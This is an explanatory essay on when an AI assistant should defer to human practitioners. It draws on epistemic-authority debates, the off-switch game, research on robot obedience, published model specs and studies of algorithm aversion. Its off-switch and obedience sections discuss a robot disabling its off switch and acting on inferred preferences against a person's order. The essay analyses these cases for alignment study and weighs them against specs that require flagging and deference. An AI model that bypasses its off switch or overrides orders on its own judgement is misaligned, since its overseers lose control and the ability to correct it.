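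Pozzi and colleagues describe a medical disagreement in which a trial is harder to arrange. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gut bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers close monitoring without treatment. Clots in the lung can kill, but small ones may not always need treatment, especially in patients who are likely to bleed.

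A doctor who monitors the patient can still start the drug if the patient gets worse, but nobody can undo a major bleed. This gives the assistant more reason to defer to the doctor, as long as monitoring would reveal a change in time to act. The doctor and the assistant could agree in advance which signs would lead to treatment. Pozzi and colleagues also note that the doctor and the system could both be wrong. A shorter course of blood thinners, with a lower risk of bleeding, might be better than either plan.

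### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

While training as a pilot, the philosopher Bocheński planned a long flight and calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor gave no answer, got into a plane and set off. Bocheński eventually did as he was told. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, uses the story to ask what a person should do with their own reasons when someone who knows more disagrees.

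According to preemption, the instructor's judgement should replace Bocheński's own reasons, whereas according to the total evidence view it is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest. Joseph Raz developed preemption as an account of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Zagzebski expects people to stop weighing their own reasons, but not to forget them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may know that stopping will make them late, but doesn't weigh this against the law.

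The main argument for preemption appeals to track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version, which can be applied to the trainee and the instructor as follows:

1. On questions of this kind, the trainee is wrong more often than the instructor.
2. The trainee has no other information that would help to decide who is right in a particular case.
3. Suppose the trainee makes a judgement first and then gives the instructor's view some extra weight. This will change the trainee's mind in some cases but not in others.
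4. Where the trainee ends up agreeing with the instructor, the trainee is wrong only as often as the instructor is. Where they still disagree, the trainee is wrong as often as before.
5. The trainee will therefore make the fewest mistakes by adopting the instructor's judgement every time.

Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing which light will flash next. If the light is green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, which would make them right about 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time.

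The argument depends heavily on its second premise. The rats' approach works because they can't predict when the next light will be red. But Bocheński might have had evidence of his own, such as a storm warning issued after the instructor last checked the weather. The cases in which he still disagreed would then include those where that evidence was strong. He could be right in most of his disagreements, so the fourth premise would fail.

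The weighting formula leads to the same conclusion. A less accurate judge deserves no weight when their estimate is just the better judge's plus noise, so preemption is correct in that case. But with $r = 0.2$, dropping the less accurate estimate gives up an 18% reduction in error variance. Preemption can also hide a risk even when it doesn't change the verdict. After the nervous machinist's objection, the recommendation of 640 is still 82% likely to be right, so an assistant asked only whether it was right would still say yes. But the risk of a mistake has risen from 10% to 18%, which matters when one mistake costs nine times as much as the other.

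Lackey objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject an outrageous claim, because it sets aside the evidence they would need. According to Jäger, Zagzebski replies that a patient whose doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day should stop treating the doctor as an authority. That is sensible, but the patient needs to use what they already know about pills to recognise that the prescription is absurd. Similarly, an assistant needs its own understanding of the work to notice that a machinist has typed 4800 instead of 480.

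Preemptionists reply that a good authority has usually considered the other person's reasons already, so weighing them again would count them twice. An assistant does risk double counting when a nurse's worry has already raised a patient's risk score. But the second source should get less weight if it partly overlaps with the first, and no weight only if it overlaps completely.

Preemption is more convincing as a rule for people who weigh evidence badly. Lackey mentions Paulina Sliwa's argument that someone who worries that their moral judgement is biased can't rely on further reflection, because the same bias may affect it. The clinicians who found too many exceptions to a formula would also have done better by always following it, even if some of their reasons for making exceptions were good. An assistant that can't estimate how much weight a machinist's objection deserves might also do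 better with a fixed rule for each type of job.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to people who consult AI systems. Lange argues that preemption is especially risky here, because users may overestimate a system with a good record and often can't see how it reached its answer. On Lange's total evidence view, a person should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

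- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

The fourth condition covers the machinist, who can hear the cut when the assistant cannot. Lange suggests that people either give the system their reasons and ask it to reassess, or weigh those reasons against its answer themselves. A machinist who can say only "it sounds wrong" gives the assistant little new information for reassessing its answer, but the assistant can still consider the machinist's track record.

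An assistant could also apply Lange's conditions in reverse, hesitating to defer if the machinist is working with an unfamiliar material, has often been wrong about such cuts, disagrees with an equally good colleague, or doesn't know something the assistant does.

If the machinist and the assistant each regard the other as the authority, under preemption they would swap answers. The machinist would adopt 640 and the assistant 480, so they would still disagree. If they instead weighed both estimates and agreed on how accurate each was, they would arrive at the same figure.

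### Better information or better reasoning

A person can deserve deference because they know more about the case or because they reason better about what is known. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may have excellent information but draw poor conclusions from it because he is drunk, or may be sober and reason perfectly but not know that someone has been seeding the clouds to make it rain.

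In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), Ned Hall similarly distinguishes database experts, who have more information, from analyst experts, who are better at judging what it shows.

Elga calls an advisor an "expert" if one should defer to both their information and their reasoning, and a "guru" if one should defer to their reasoning but has information that they lack. Suppose the advisor's probabilities are $P'$, one's own are $P$, and $X$ is one's extra information. The rules for any claim $H$ are then

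$$\text{expert: } P(H \mid \text{advisor has } P') = P'(H)$$

$$\text{guru: } P(H \mid \text{advisor has } P') = P'(H \mid X).$$

If a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, someone who has seeded the clouds should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding, rather than 5%.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, since even a trusted forecaster would lose credibility by predicting a rain of eggplants. *Deference done better* proposes a demanding test, which is whether you would rather use the other person's opinions than your own, whatever the decision. By this test, an assistant might leave decisions about strange noises to the machinist, but probably not decisions about how to schedule 300 brackets.

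Tacit knowledge can justify deferring to an expert both for their better information and for their better judgment, but only within a narrow range. The machinist has better information because they can hear the cut, and their trained ear also makes them better at judging what the sound means. A microphone would give the assistant the same information but not the trained ear. The radiologists who looked at the same X-rays as eight algorithms are evidence that people can add something without extra information. If the machinist knows the cutter has been resharpened but hasn't mentioned it, that fact gives them only better information.

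The assistant should usually give the machinist's reading of the sound a lot of weight but should itself combine that reading with wear records, costs and delivery dates, because neither advantage makes the machinist better at combining them.

The assistant should also judge the machinist's reasoning by broken cutters and other results that don't depend on the assistant's recommendations. Elga points out that it would be absurd to conclude that you are the better judge simply by noting each disagreement and assuming the other person made most of the mistakes. An assistant would do this if it marked an objection as wrong whenever its own model still favoured 640.

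When the assistant knows something the machinist doesn't, it can follow the guru rule by sharing the information and asking again. Suppose a sensor shows that the mill's bearings are warm, and warm bearings make this mill howl. The assistant could tell the machinist and ask whether the cut still sounds wrong. If the machinist says warm bearings would explain the sound, the assistant has much less reason to slow down. If the machinist listens again and says this is a different noise, the objection deserves more weight than before, because the machinist has now considered the assistant's best alternative explanation.

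## Disagreements about the goal rather than the facts

A machinist who wants a feed rate of 480 may agree about every fact of the cut with an assistant that recommends 640. Suppose the assistant's objective counts only machine time and broken cutters, while the machinist also cares how the brackets look, because they will be visible once the customer mounts them. A faster feed leaves coarser tool marks, so neither rate is a mistake, since each is the best one for its goal.

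The weighting formula doesn't apply to two different goals, because goals have no errors to cancel out. A rate of 598 might leave marks the customer dislikes and still waste time.

### Goals that people cannot write down

An experienced person may sense that a recommendation neglects something without being able to say what. People seldom list everything they want from a job, and often notice an aim only when something threatens it. The machinist may have learned what a good bracket looks like from years of seeing which parts the foreman sent back, rather than from a written standard. "It sounds wrong" could be a prediction that the cutter will break or a judgment that a decent shop wouldn't cut metal like this.

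*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes rather than shows that people cannot correctly write down their own utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much a person values them. It compares this problem to the one studied in the economic theory of incomplete contracts, where no contract can cover every situation in advance. The gaps that Spangher and colleagues found between stated criteria and people's actual choices are some evidence for the assumption.

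An assistant can often tell which kind of disagreement it faces by asking, "If you knew the cutter would survive at 640, would you still want 480?" If the answer is yes, at least part of the objection is about the goal. The assistant can then ask how much extra time per bracket the slower feed would be worth. A machinist who would accept 120 more seconds but not 200 values whatever the objective leaves out at more than the 100 seconds that 480 adds. The assistant can include that value in its objective even if no one can yet say what was left out.

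### Why accuracy records settle nothing

Suppose the shop ran 100 jobs at 640 despite the machinist's objections, and the cutter broke on 5 of them. The shop's log records broken cutters but not surface finish, so by that measure the machinist was wrong 95 times. If 70 of those jobs came out with ugly marks, the machinist was right at least 70 times by their own standard. Both counts are correct, and running more jobs would not show which one the shop should care about.

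The swapping test that Alur and colleagues devised has the same limit, because someone has to choose the outcome before running it, and whoever does so takes a side on the goal. A machinist who fails the test when the outcome is a broken cutter might pass when the outcome is a customer complaint.

Records become useful again once people agree on what to measure. The machinist could be right that finish matters but wrong that a speed of 480 improves it, and the shop can check by cutting a few brackets at each speed.

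### A Nebraska farm competition

The same decisions can look good or bad depending on the measure. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) describes a trial in the university's TAPS farm management competition, where experienced producers manage similar plots. Researchers gave ChatGPT-4o data on soil, weather and the farm's past performance, and used it to make decisions throughout the growing cycle.

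The plot managed with ChatGPT-4o had a statistically higher yield than the average farmer's plot and ranked in the top third of all participants, but it used irrigation water less efficiently than average and was not the most profitable. If a farmer had told the assistant to stop watering sooner, following that advice might have lowered the yield but improved water efficiency.

The profit result is weak evidence of how well the AI performed, because the AI did not make the marketing decisions, and the fairly simple way the grain was sold limited the returns. The researchers also occasionally adjusted the AI's recommendations, so the yield can't be credited to the AI alone. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better on every measure.

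A newer model would still need a goal. ChatGPT-4o sometimes lacked inputs such as irrigation costs. If a system has no price for water, its calculations give little reason to use less as long as more water adds some grain. An apparently bad goal may therefore be partly a gap in the data, which the farmer could fill with a water bill. But the bill might not include the cost to neighbours who draw on the same groundwater, and a farmer who uses less for their sake has an aim that the farm's accounts don't include.

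### The off-switch game

A system that might have the wrong objective can do better by letting a person stop it, even when it thinks its plan is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game between a robot and a person. The robot has an action in mind but isn't sure how much the person would value the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero in either case.

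Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average,

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

If the robot waits and the person is a perfect judge, good actions go ahead and bad ones do not:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting immediately, because the person prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. The robot benefits from waiting even though it is more likely to be right than wrong.

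People also make mistakes. Let $q$ now be the fraction of the time that the person makes the wrong choice, whether by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. The value of waiting becomes

$$0.6(1-q) \times 10 + 0.4q \times (-10) = 6 - 10q.$$

This is more than 2 as long as $q$ is below 0.4. If the person errs 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, so the robot should still defer. If the person chooses by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, so the robot should not defer.

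The more confident the robot is that an action is good, the more accurate the person must be for waiting to be better than acting. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth $9 - 10q$, where $q$ is the probability that the person errs, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than 10% of the time. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be.

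If a bad action is worth −50 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −14, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Waiting is then worth $6 - 26q$, which is better than switching off only while $q$ is below about 0.23. The person has to be more reliable than before because switching off is now a better alternative to asking than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Compared with the robot's best alternative, the gain from waiting is

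$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit that arises because the person's choices depend on what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. A machinist who refuses anything above 480 out of habit, whatever it does to the brackets, adds nothing to the first term, so there is no benefit in waiting for their verdict.

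Their example of a bad judge is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't tell whether anything was wrong, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when it was as uncertain as its evidence warranted. An overconfident system is hard to correct, but developers can't solve the problem by making it doubt everything, because an underconfident system is ineffective. Extra doubt reduced the system's usefulness more when it had more options to choose from.

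*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error. The original used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and a simple model of human mistakes, both of which are usually unrealistic. In the extended version, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot can have reason to wait even if it doesn't know why the person might object. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what someone wanted could make a disastrous choice if it lacked a key fact that the person had. So an assistant can have good reason to pause even when it is unsure whether the machinist is worried about the cutter or the finish.

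In the game, the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. An assistant in a machine shop has other sources, such as the customer's order. The game therefore supports asking the machinist, but doesn't show that asking is always the best way to find out what the shop wants.

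### When obedience does worse

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but over many jobs an assistant can learn what someone wants from their orders, and may then recognise an order that doesn't fit. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders a robot to take an action at each step. The person knows how much each feature of the result matters, but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve those preferences. The robot sees only the orders and can decide whether to follow them.

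Suppose a machinist has asked for a slow feed on 19 batches of visible brackets and a fast feed on every hidden batch. On the twentieth visible batch, the machinist types in the fast rate. An obedient assistant would cut the batch fast, but one that had inferred the machinist's aim would suspect a slip, because the first 19 orders are better evidence of what the machinist wants than the last one is.

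Milli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes errs, a robot that makes the best use of past orders does better on average than one that always obeys. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain from using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of it.

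These results assume that the robot's model uses the correct set of features. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, in simulations with ten features and ten possible actions. A robot whose model left out features that people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct set, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

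An assistant that leaves surface finish out of the machinist's possible aims could make the first of these errors. It would treat each request for a slower feed as a mistake about breakage, and so become more confident in overruling the machinist when it should become less confident. Developers would do better to include some irrelevant aims than to omit a relevant one.

The assistant can also look for signs that its list of what matters is incomplete. If the machinist asks for a setting that takes longer and is no less likely to break the cutter, no way of weighting time against breakage could justify the order. One such order could be a mistake, but if they keep coming, the assistant is probably missing something. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one separately, whether the preferences it would infer from that order would lead it to choose the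 same action. If they often didn't, the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

Real people's errors often have a pattern, unlike the random errors of the simulated people. If a machinist always asks for 480 out of habit, an assistant that learns from orders could mistake the habit for a preference. Milli and colleagues accept that people do not behave like their model. They conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

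### Whose aims count

In both models, one person's preferences define success. But a practitioner often acts for other people, so their objection may be about someone else's goal.

Some choices are the machinist's to make, such as how to arrange the bench or which of two equally good cutting sequences to use. The machinist doesn't need a record of being right to make them. The assistant can mention any drawback once and then do as the machinist asks.

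Surface finish is different, because the customer wants the brackets and the employer pays for the machine time. The machinist may be the best available source on what the customer will accept, so the objection is good evidence, though not conclusive. The assistant could check the order or suggest a phone call. If the customer would be happy with brackets cut at 640, a finer finish would add more than eight hours of machine time to a batch of 300, at the employer's expense. Employers would differ on whether to pay for that pride in the work. The same question arises when bakers override a recommendation for reasons of craft.

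In medicine, the patient usually decides the goal. In Pozzi and colleagues' case of the 75-year-old with a blood clot, the doctor may judge the risk of bleeding better than the AI system does. But neither the doctor nor the system is entitled to decide for the patient how much risk of bleeding to accept to avoid a dangerous clot, because that isn't a medical fact. A doctor who has talked to the patient may object to a full dose because it conflicts with what the patient said. The system should take that objection seriously as a report of the patient's wishes, and can suggest asking the patient again if the report is unclear.

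A farmer can decide to accept a smaller harvest in return for free weekends, since the farmer bears the loss. But knowing the field well doesn't give a farmer the right to take more than an agreed share from a common water supply. An assistant should be less willing to defer on that decision than on when to plant.

One objection can involve several people's aims. A machinist may prefer a slower feed because it makes the shift less tiring. The employer shouldn't ignore that interest, especially if tiredness causes accidents, but the employer also has a say in how many brackets the shop makes. The assistant shouldn't quietly choose a side, but it can tell the machinist how much the slower feed would reduce output and leave the two of them to agree on a pace.

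### What developers tell their models to do

Companies that build AI models also publish rules on how far a model should follow a person it disagrees with. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

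*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warnings against two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated. But one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the person's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has already made.

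Milli and colleagues' ideal robot would break this rule, because it acts on the preferences it infers even when the latest order contradicts them. Under the Spec, a model may make the same inference but should raise the matter with the user instead of acting on it. This corresponds to announcing the action and waiting in the off-switch game. For the twentieth batch of brackets, the assistant would ask whether the machinist meant to type the fast rate, and use that rate if the machinist said yes.

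Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the Spec's chain of command, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. An employer who builds a shop assistant could therefore set a delivery target that the machinist can't change, but let the machinist choose the feed rate. A patient who gives the model no instructions is outside this chain, but is covered by the Spec's other values, under which the model should minimise harm, attend to the circumstances of those it affects and follow professional norms.

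Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code focuses on keeping people in control and will guide model development from 2027 onward. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions concern who has the final say, and a model could follow them while telling the user that it disagrees.

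Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more than OpenAI's rules do. The two are close on this point, however. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should flag a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the final decision of the person it is working for, and should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It is often hard to say where a nurse's or a machinist's purview ends.

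Written principles may not help a model much with disagreements about the goal. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict. A harder example would be a machinist who wants to spend eight hours of the employer's time on a finish that the customer never asked for but might notice.

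## Algorithm aversion and justified overrides

A machinist who turns down the recommended feed may dislike taking advice from a computer. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement even when one knows that the algorithm is more accurate, and experiments have found it repeatedly. People also override algorithms because they have private information or a different aim. Field studies have found that some overrides raised profits and many lowered them.

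### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or on human judgement. In the first, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. The model performed the same task using the same facts.

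Depending on their group, participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

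Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's results, and the model did better for 610 of them (82%). In two of the experiments, people ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers and made errors almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform made people less willing to use it in those experiments too.

The participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger mistakes barely changed their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who excuses their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake. A machinist who watches one cutter break at the recommended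 feed might similarly give up on the assistant, even if its settings break fewer cutters than the machinist's own.

### A little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers looked for a remedy. They asked 288 people to predict how school students had done on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them relied on the model.

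The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, 71% when they could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. Few people used the full adjustment allowed. On average, they moved the predictions by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.33 when it was 2.

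Letting people make large changes worked less well. In the experiment on air passengers, some people could replace any 10 of the model's 20 predictions with whatever they liked. They were as willing to use the model as people who could make only small adjustments, but no more accurate than people who could not change its predictions.

Professionals want this kind of control too. The University of Vermont reports on a study of more than 2,000 crop advisors in North America, who help farmers with decisions about fertiliser, pests and irrigation. The advisors preferred AI tools that let them edit the recommendations and check them in the field.

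A narrow limit on adjustments was harmless in the experiments because participants had no information that the model lacked, but it could be dangerous in a machine shop. A limit of 2% would let the machinist slow the feed from 640 mm a minute to about 627. That might make the machinist happier with the assistant, but it would do little to reduce the danger if the cutter were cracked. A shop could instead let machinists make any change and have the assistant ask a question only when the change is large.

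### When people prefer the algorithm

People often welcome an algorithm's advice before they have seen it fail. In experiments published in 2019, participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised their estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. When predicting the chart positions of pop songs, participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 37% of the way towards it, compared with 21% for those who thought it came from other people. Participants also gave more weight to advice they thought was algorithmic when predicting whether two strangers would be attracted to each other.

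Another of these experiments used the air passenger task and let people choose whose estimate would determine their pay. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, and when it was their own, 66% did. This fits the earlier results, because nobody had yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. It also suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a preference for one's own opinion.

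The researchers also compared 70 professional forecasters who worked in American national security with 301 people recruited online. The professionals were harder to persuade. They gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts ended up less accurate than the online group's. The accuracy comparison covered only three questions, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that happened, so it is weak evidence that ignoring advice generally makes professionals less accurate. Professionals who ignore everyone's advice are also not averse to algorithms in particular, as with a machinist who ignores both the assistant and the foreman.

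*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. On average, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought that it was more capable than humans and that the decision did not need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. A machinist might therefore accept the assistant's feed rate for a standard bracket but not for an old casting unlike any other.

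Both conditions concern what people believe about the AI and the decision, and those beliefs may be right. The meta-analysis uses "aversion" for any preference for humans over AI, so its figures don't measure how often people reject advice they know is better.

A survey of a representative sample of German farmers in autumn 2024 found that algorithm aversion was an important factor in whether they intended to use an AI tool that advises on spraying wheat with fungicide. The survey measured intentions and willingness to pay, not harvests, so it can't show whether a farmer who turned the tool down would have lost anything.

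### Other reasons to override

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, preferring one's own judgement was a mistake because the model had all the same facts. But a machinist may have information that the assistant lacks, such as the sound of the cut. An override is justified when the practitioner's private information or legitimate aims support it. As with calibrated deference, this depends on the information people had at the time.

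Even an unjustified override may not be due to algorithm aversion. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people who used AI predictions to check facts gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was, and less because they underestimated the AI. More evidence of the assistant's accuracy may do little to help such people. Showing them how their own past judgements turned out could help more.

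People sometimes reject an accurate system because it takes too much work to use. The crop advisors preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little typing over "ultra-accurate" ones that required a lot of data from the farm. They might have made the same choice between two human consultants if one had wanted soil samples from every field.

### Car parts that nobody had sold before

To find out whether overrides help, a company needs to know what would have happened without them. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha set up this comparison in a year-long experiment with an American retailer of replacement car parts, according to George Mason University. The retailer's algorithm used car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag products that were not worth their shelf space. The buyers, who decided what the stores stocked, overrode the algorithm and kept more than half of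 the products it flagged.

The company wanted to know whether the buyers were acting out of pride or had knowledge that the algorithm lacked. Kesavan and Kushwaha had some stores follow the buyers' overrides and randomly selected others to ignore them. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than those that followed the algorithm.

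For products new to the market, however, following the buyers' overrides raised profits by more than 23%. The algorithm did better only on mature and declining products, but these made up the vast majority of the stock, so they largely determined the average. A company that looked only at the 5.77% figure would have taken away the buyers' discretion, including over the new products where their overrides raised profits.

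New products have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the buyers had another source of information. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through the dealer, who orders them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers find out early which parts are failing. Interviews showed that buyers and suppliers often talked about this. The experiment didn't test whether these conversations caused the 23% gain, but they are a plausible explanation. If so, the buyers' advantage was private information that they could have stated in a sentence, and the retailer might get the same benefit by asking them for it.

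Differences between groups of products can arise by chance, but another study found a similar pattern. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved on a model's forecasts when there was little historical data or the environment was uncertain, but made the forecasts worse when under pressure from other people. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, which appears to describe the same research, explains that some managers gave in to the independent store owners. According to the managers, these owners cared more about cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more stock.

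This last kind of override is hard to classify. It made the forecast less accurate, and neither the manager nor the store owner needed special knowledge of demand. But an owner who pays for the stock can reasonably want less of it than a forecast suggests. The honest solution would be to leave the forecast alone and order less.

### Bakers who made the forecasts worse

*Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) analysed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions that a bakery business made over 69 months, during which it introduced an AI system to predict sales. Staff quickly came to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. When they overrode it, the errors were larger on the whole.

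In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) examined interviews and almost a million forecasting decisions from a bakery chain in Central Europe. They found that craft workers overruled the AI deliberately and for reasons. The workers used information from their senses and immediate situation that the system didn't use, and they acted on motives that were central to their craft but made no sense in terms of economic efficiency.

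The two studies may concern the same company, since Fahse and Schmitt worked on both and both use the same kind of data. But neither abstract names the firm, and the numbers of decisions differ.

The findings are compatible in either case, because the first study measured how overrides affected accuracy and the second examined why people made them. Someone who sees an unusually busy street might be right to order more rolls, even if a dozen other overrides that week make the forecasts worse. A baker might also bake a few extra loaves so that the last customer still has a choice. The baker is deliberately making the forecast less accurate, so a low accuracy score isn't evidence that they misjudged demand.

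Forecast accuracy also didn't fully capture what the business needed. Because the AI system was meant to reduce errors and so avoid overproduction, its forecasts fell over time, and sales fell with them. A bakery that sells out doesn't learn how much more it could have sold. *Predictably Unpredictable?*, a study of demand at the bicycle maker Canyon, points out that running out of stock distorts sales figures and makes them an unreliable basis for new forecasts.

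For example, suppose customers want 110 rolls. If the bakery follows a forecast of 100, it sells all 100, and the forecast looks perfect. If a baker raises the number to 120, the bakery sells 110, and the baker's figure looks 10 too high. But if a roll costs €0.30 to make and sells for €1, the bakery earns €70 by following the forecast and €74 by following the baker. It is not clear that this happened in the bakery Fahse and Schmitt studied, but the possibility is a good reason for an assistant to check how a company scored its overrides before learning from the scores.

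### Averaging when the answer should be all or nothing

Even people who have useful private information may use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe one way this happens in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. People tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and to use about the same weight every time, whether or not they know anything extra. The researchers call this naive advice weighting. In symbols,

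$$\text{final answer} = w \times \text{own prediction} + (1-w) \times \text{algorithm's prediction},$$

where $w$ stays roughly constant. A machinist who always meets the assistant halfway would have $w = 0.5$. Here is how that could work out on two jobs:

| Job | Assistant's feed | Machinist's own figure | Best feed | Result of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 640 | 560 | 640 | 600 |
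| Machinist has seen a chip in the cutter | 640 | 480 | 480 | 560 |

On the first job, the machinist has no information that the assistant lacks, so they should leave the feed alone, but they slow it by 40. On the second, they know something decisive and should insist on 480, but they let the assistant persuade them to accept 560. Averaging is wrong both times, though it feels moderate, because the machinist overrides too much when they know nothing extra and too little when they do.

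Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested this online by asking people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. The participants did tend to use a constant weight, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced errors by 25%, because people could better tell when they had something to add. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced errors by 34%.

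A machine shop could copy the second experiment at almost no cost. The assistant might display "based on steel grade, cutter type and hours of wear; no sound". A machinist about to slow down because the cutter is old would see that the assistant has already allowed for wear, while one worried about a noise would see that it has not taken sound into account. It would be harder to tell whether the assistant has allowed for a vague feeling that the cut is wrong, since the machinist may not know whether it comes from the noise or the cutter's age.

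The wording of a question can also help separate what a person knows from what the algorithm knows. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use. An adjustment leaves out many of the random mistakes that a person's own forecast would include from facts the algorithm already handles well. The paper proves that, when people make such mistakes, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions. So "How much slower should I go because of the noise?" is probably a better question than "What feed would you use?"

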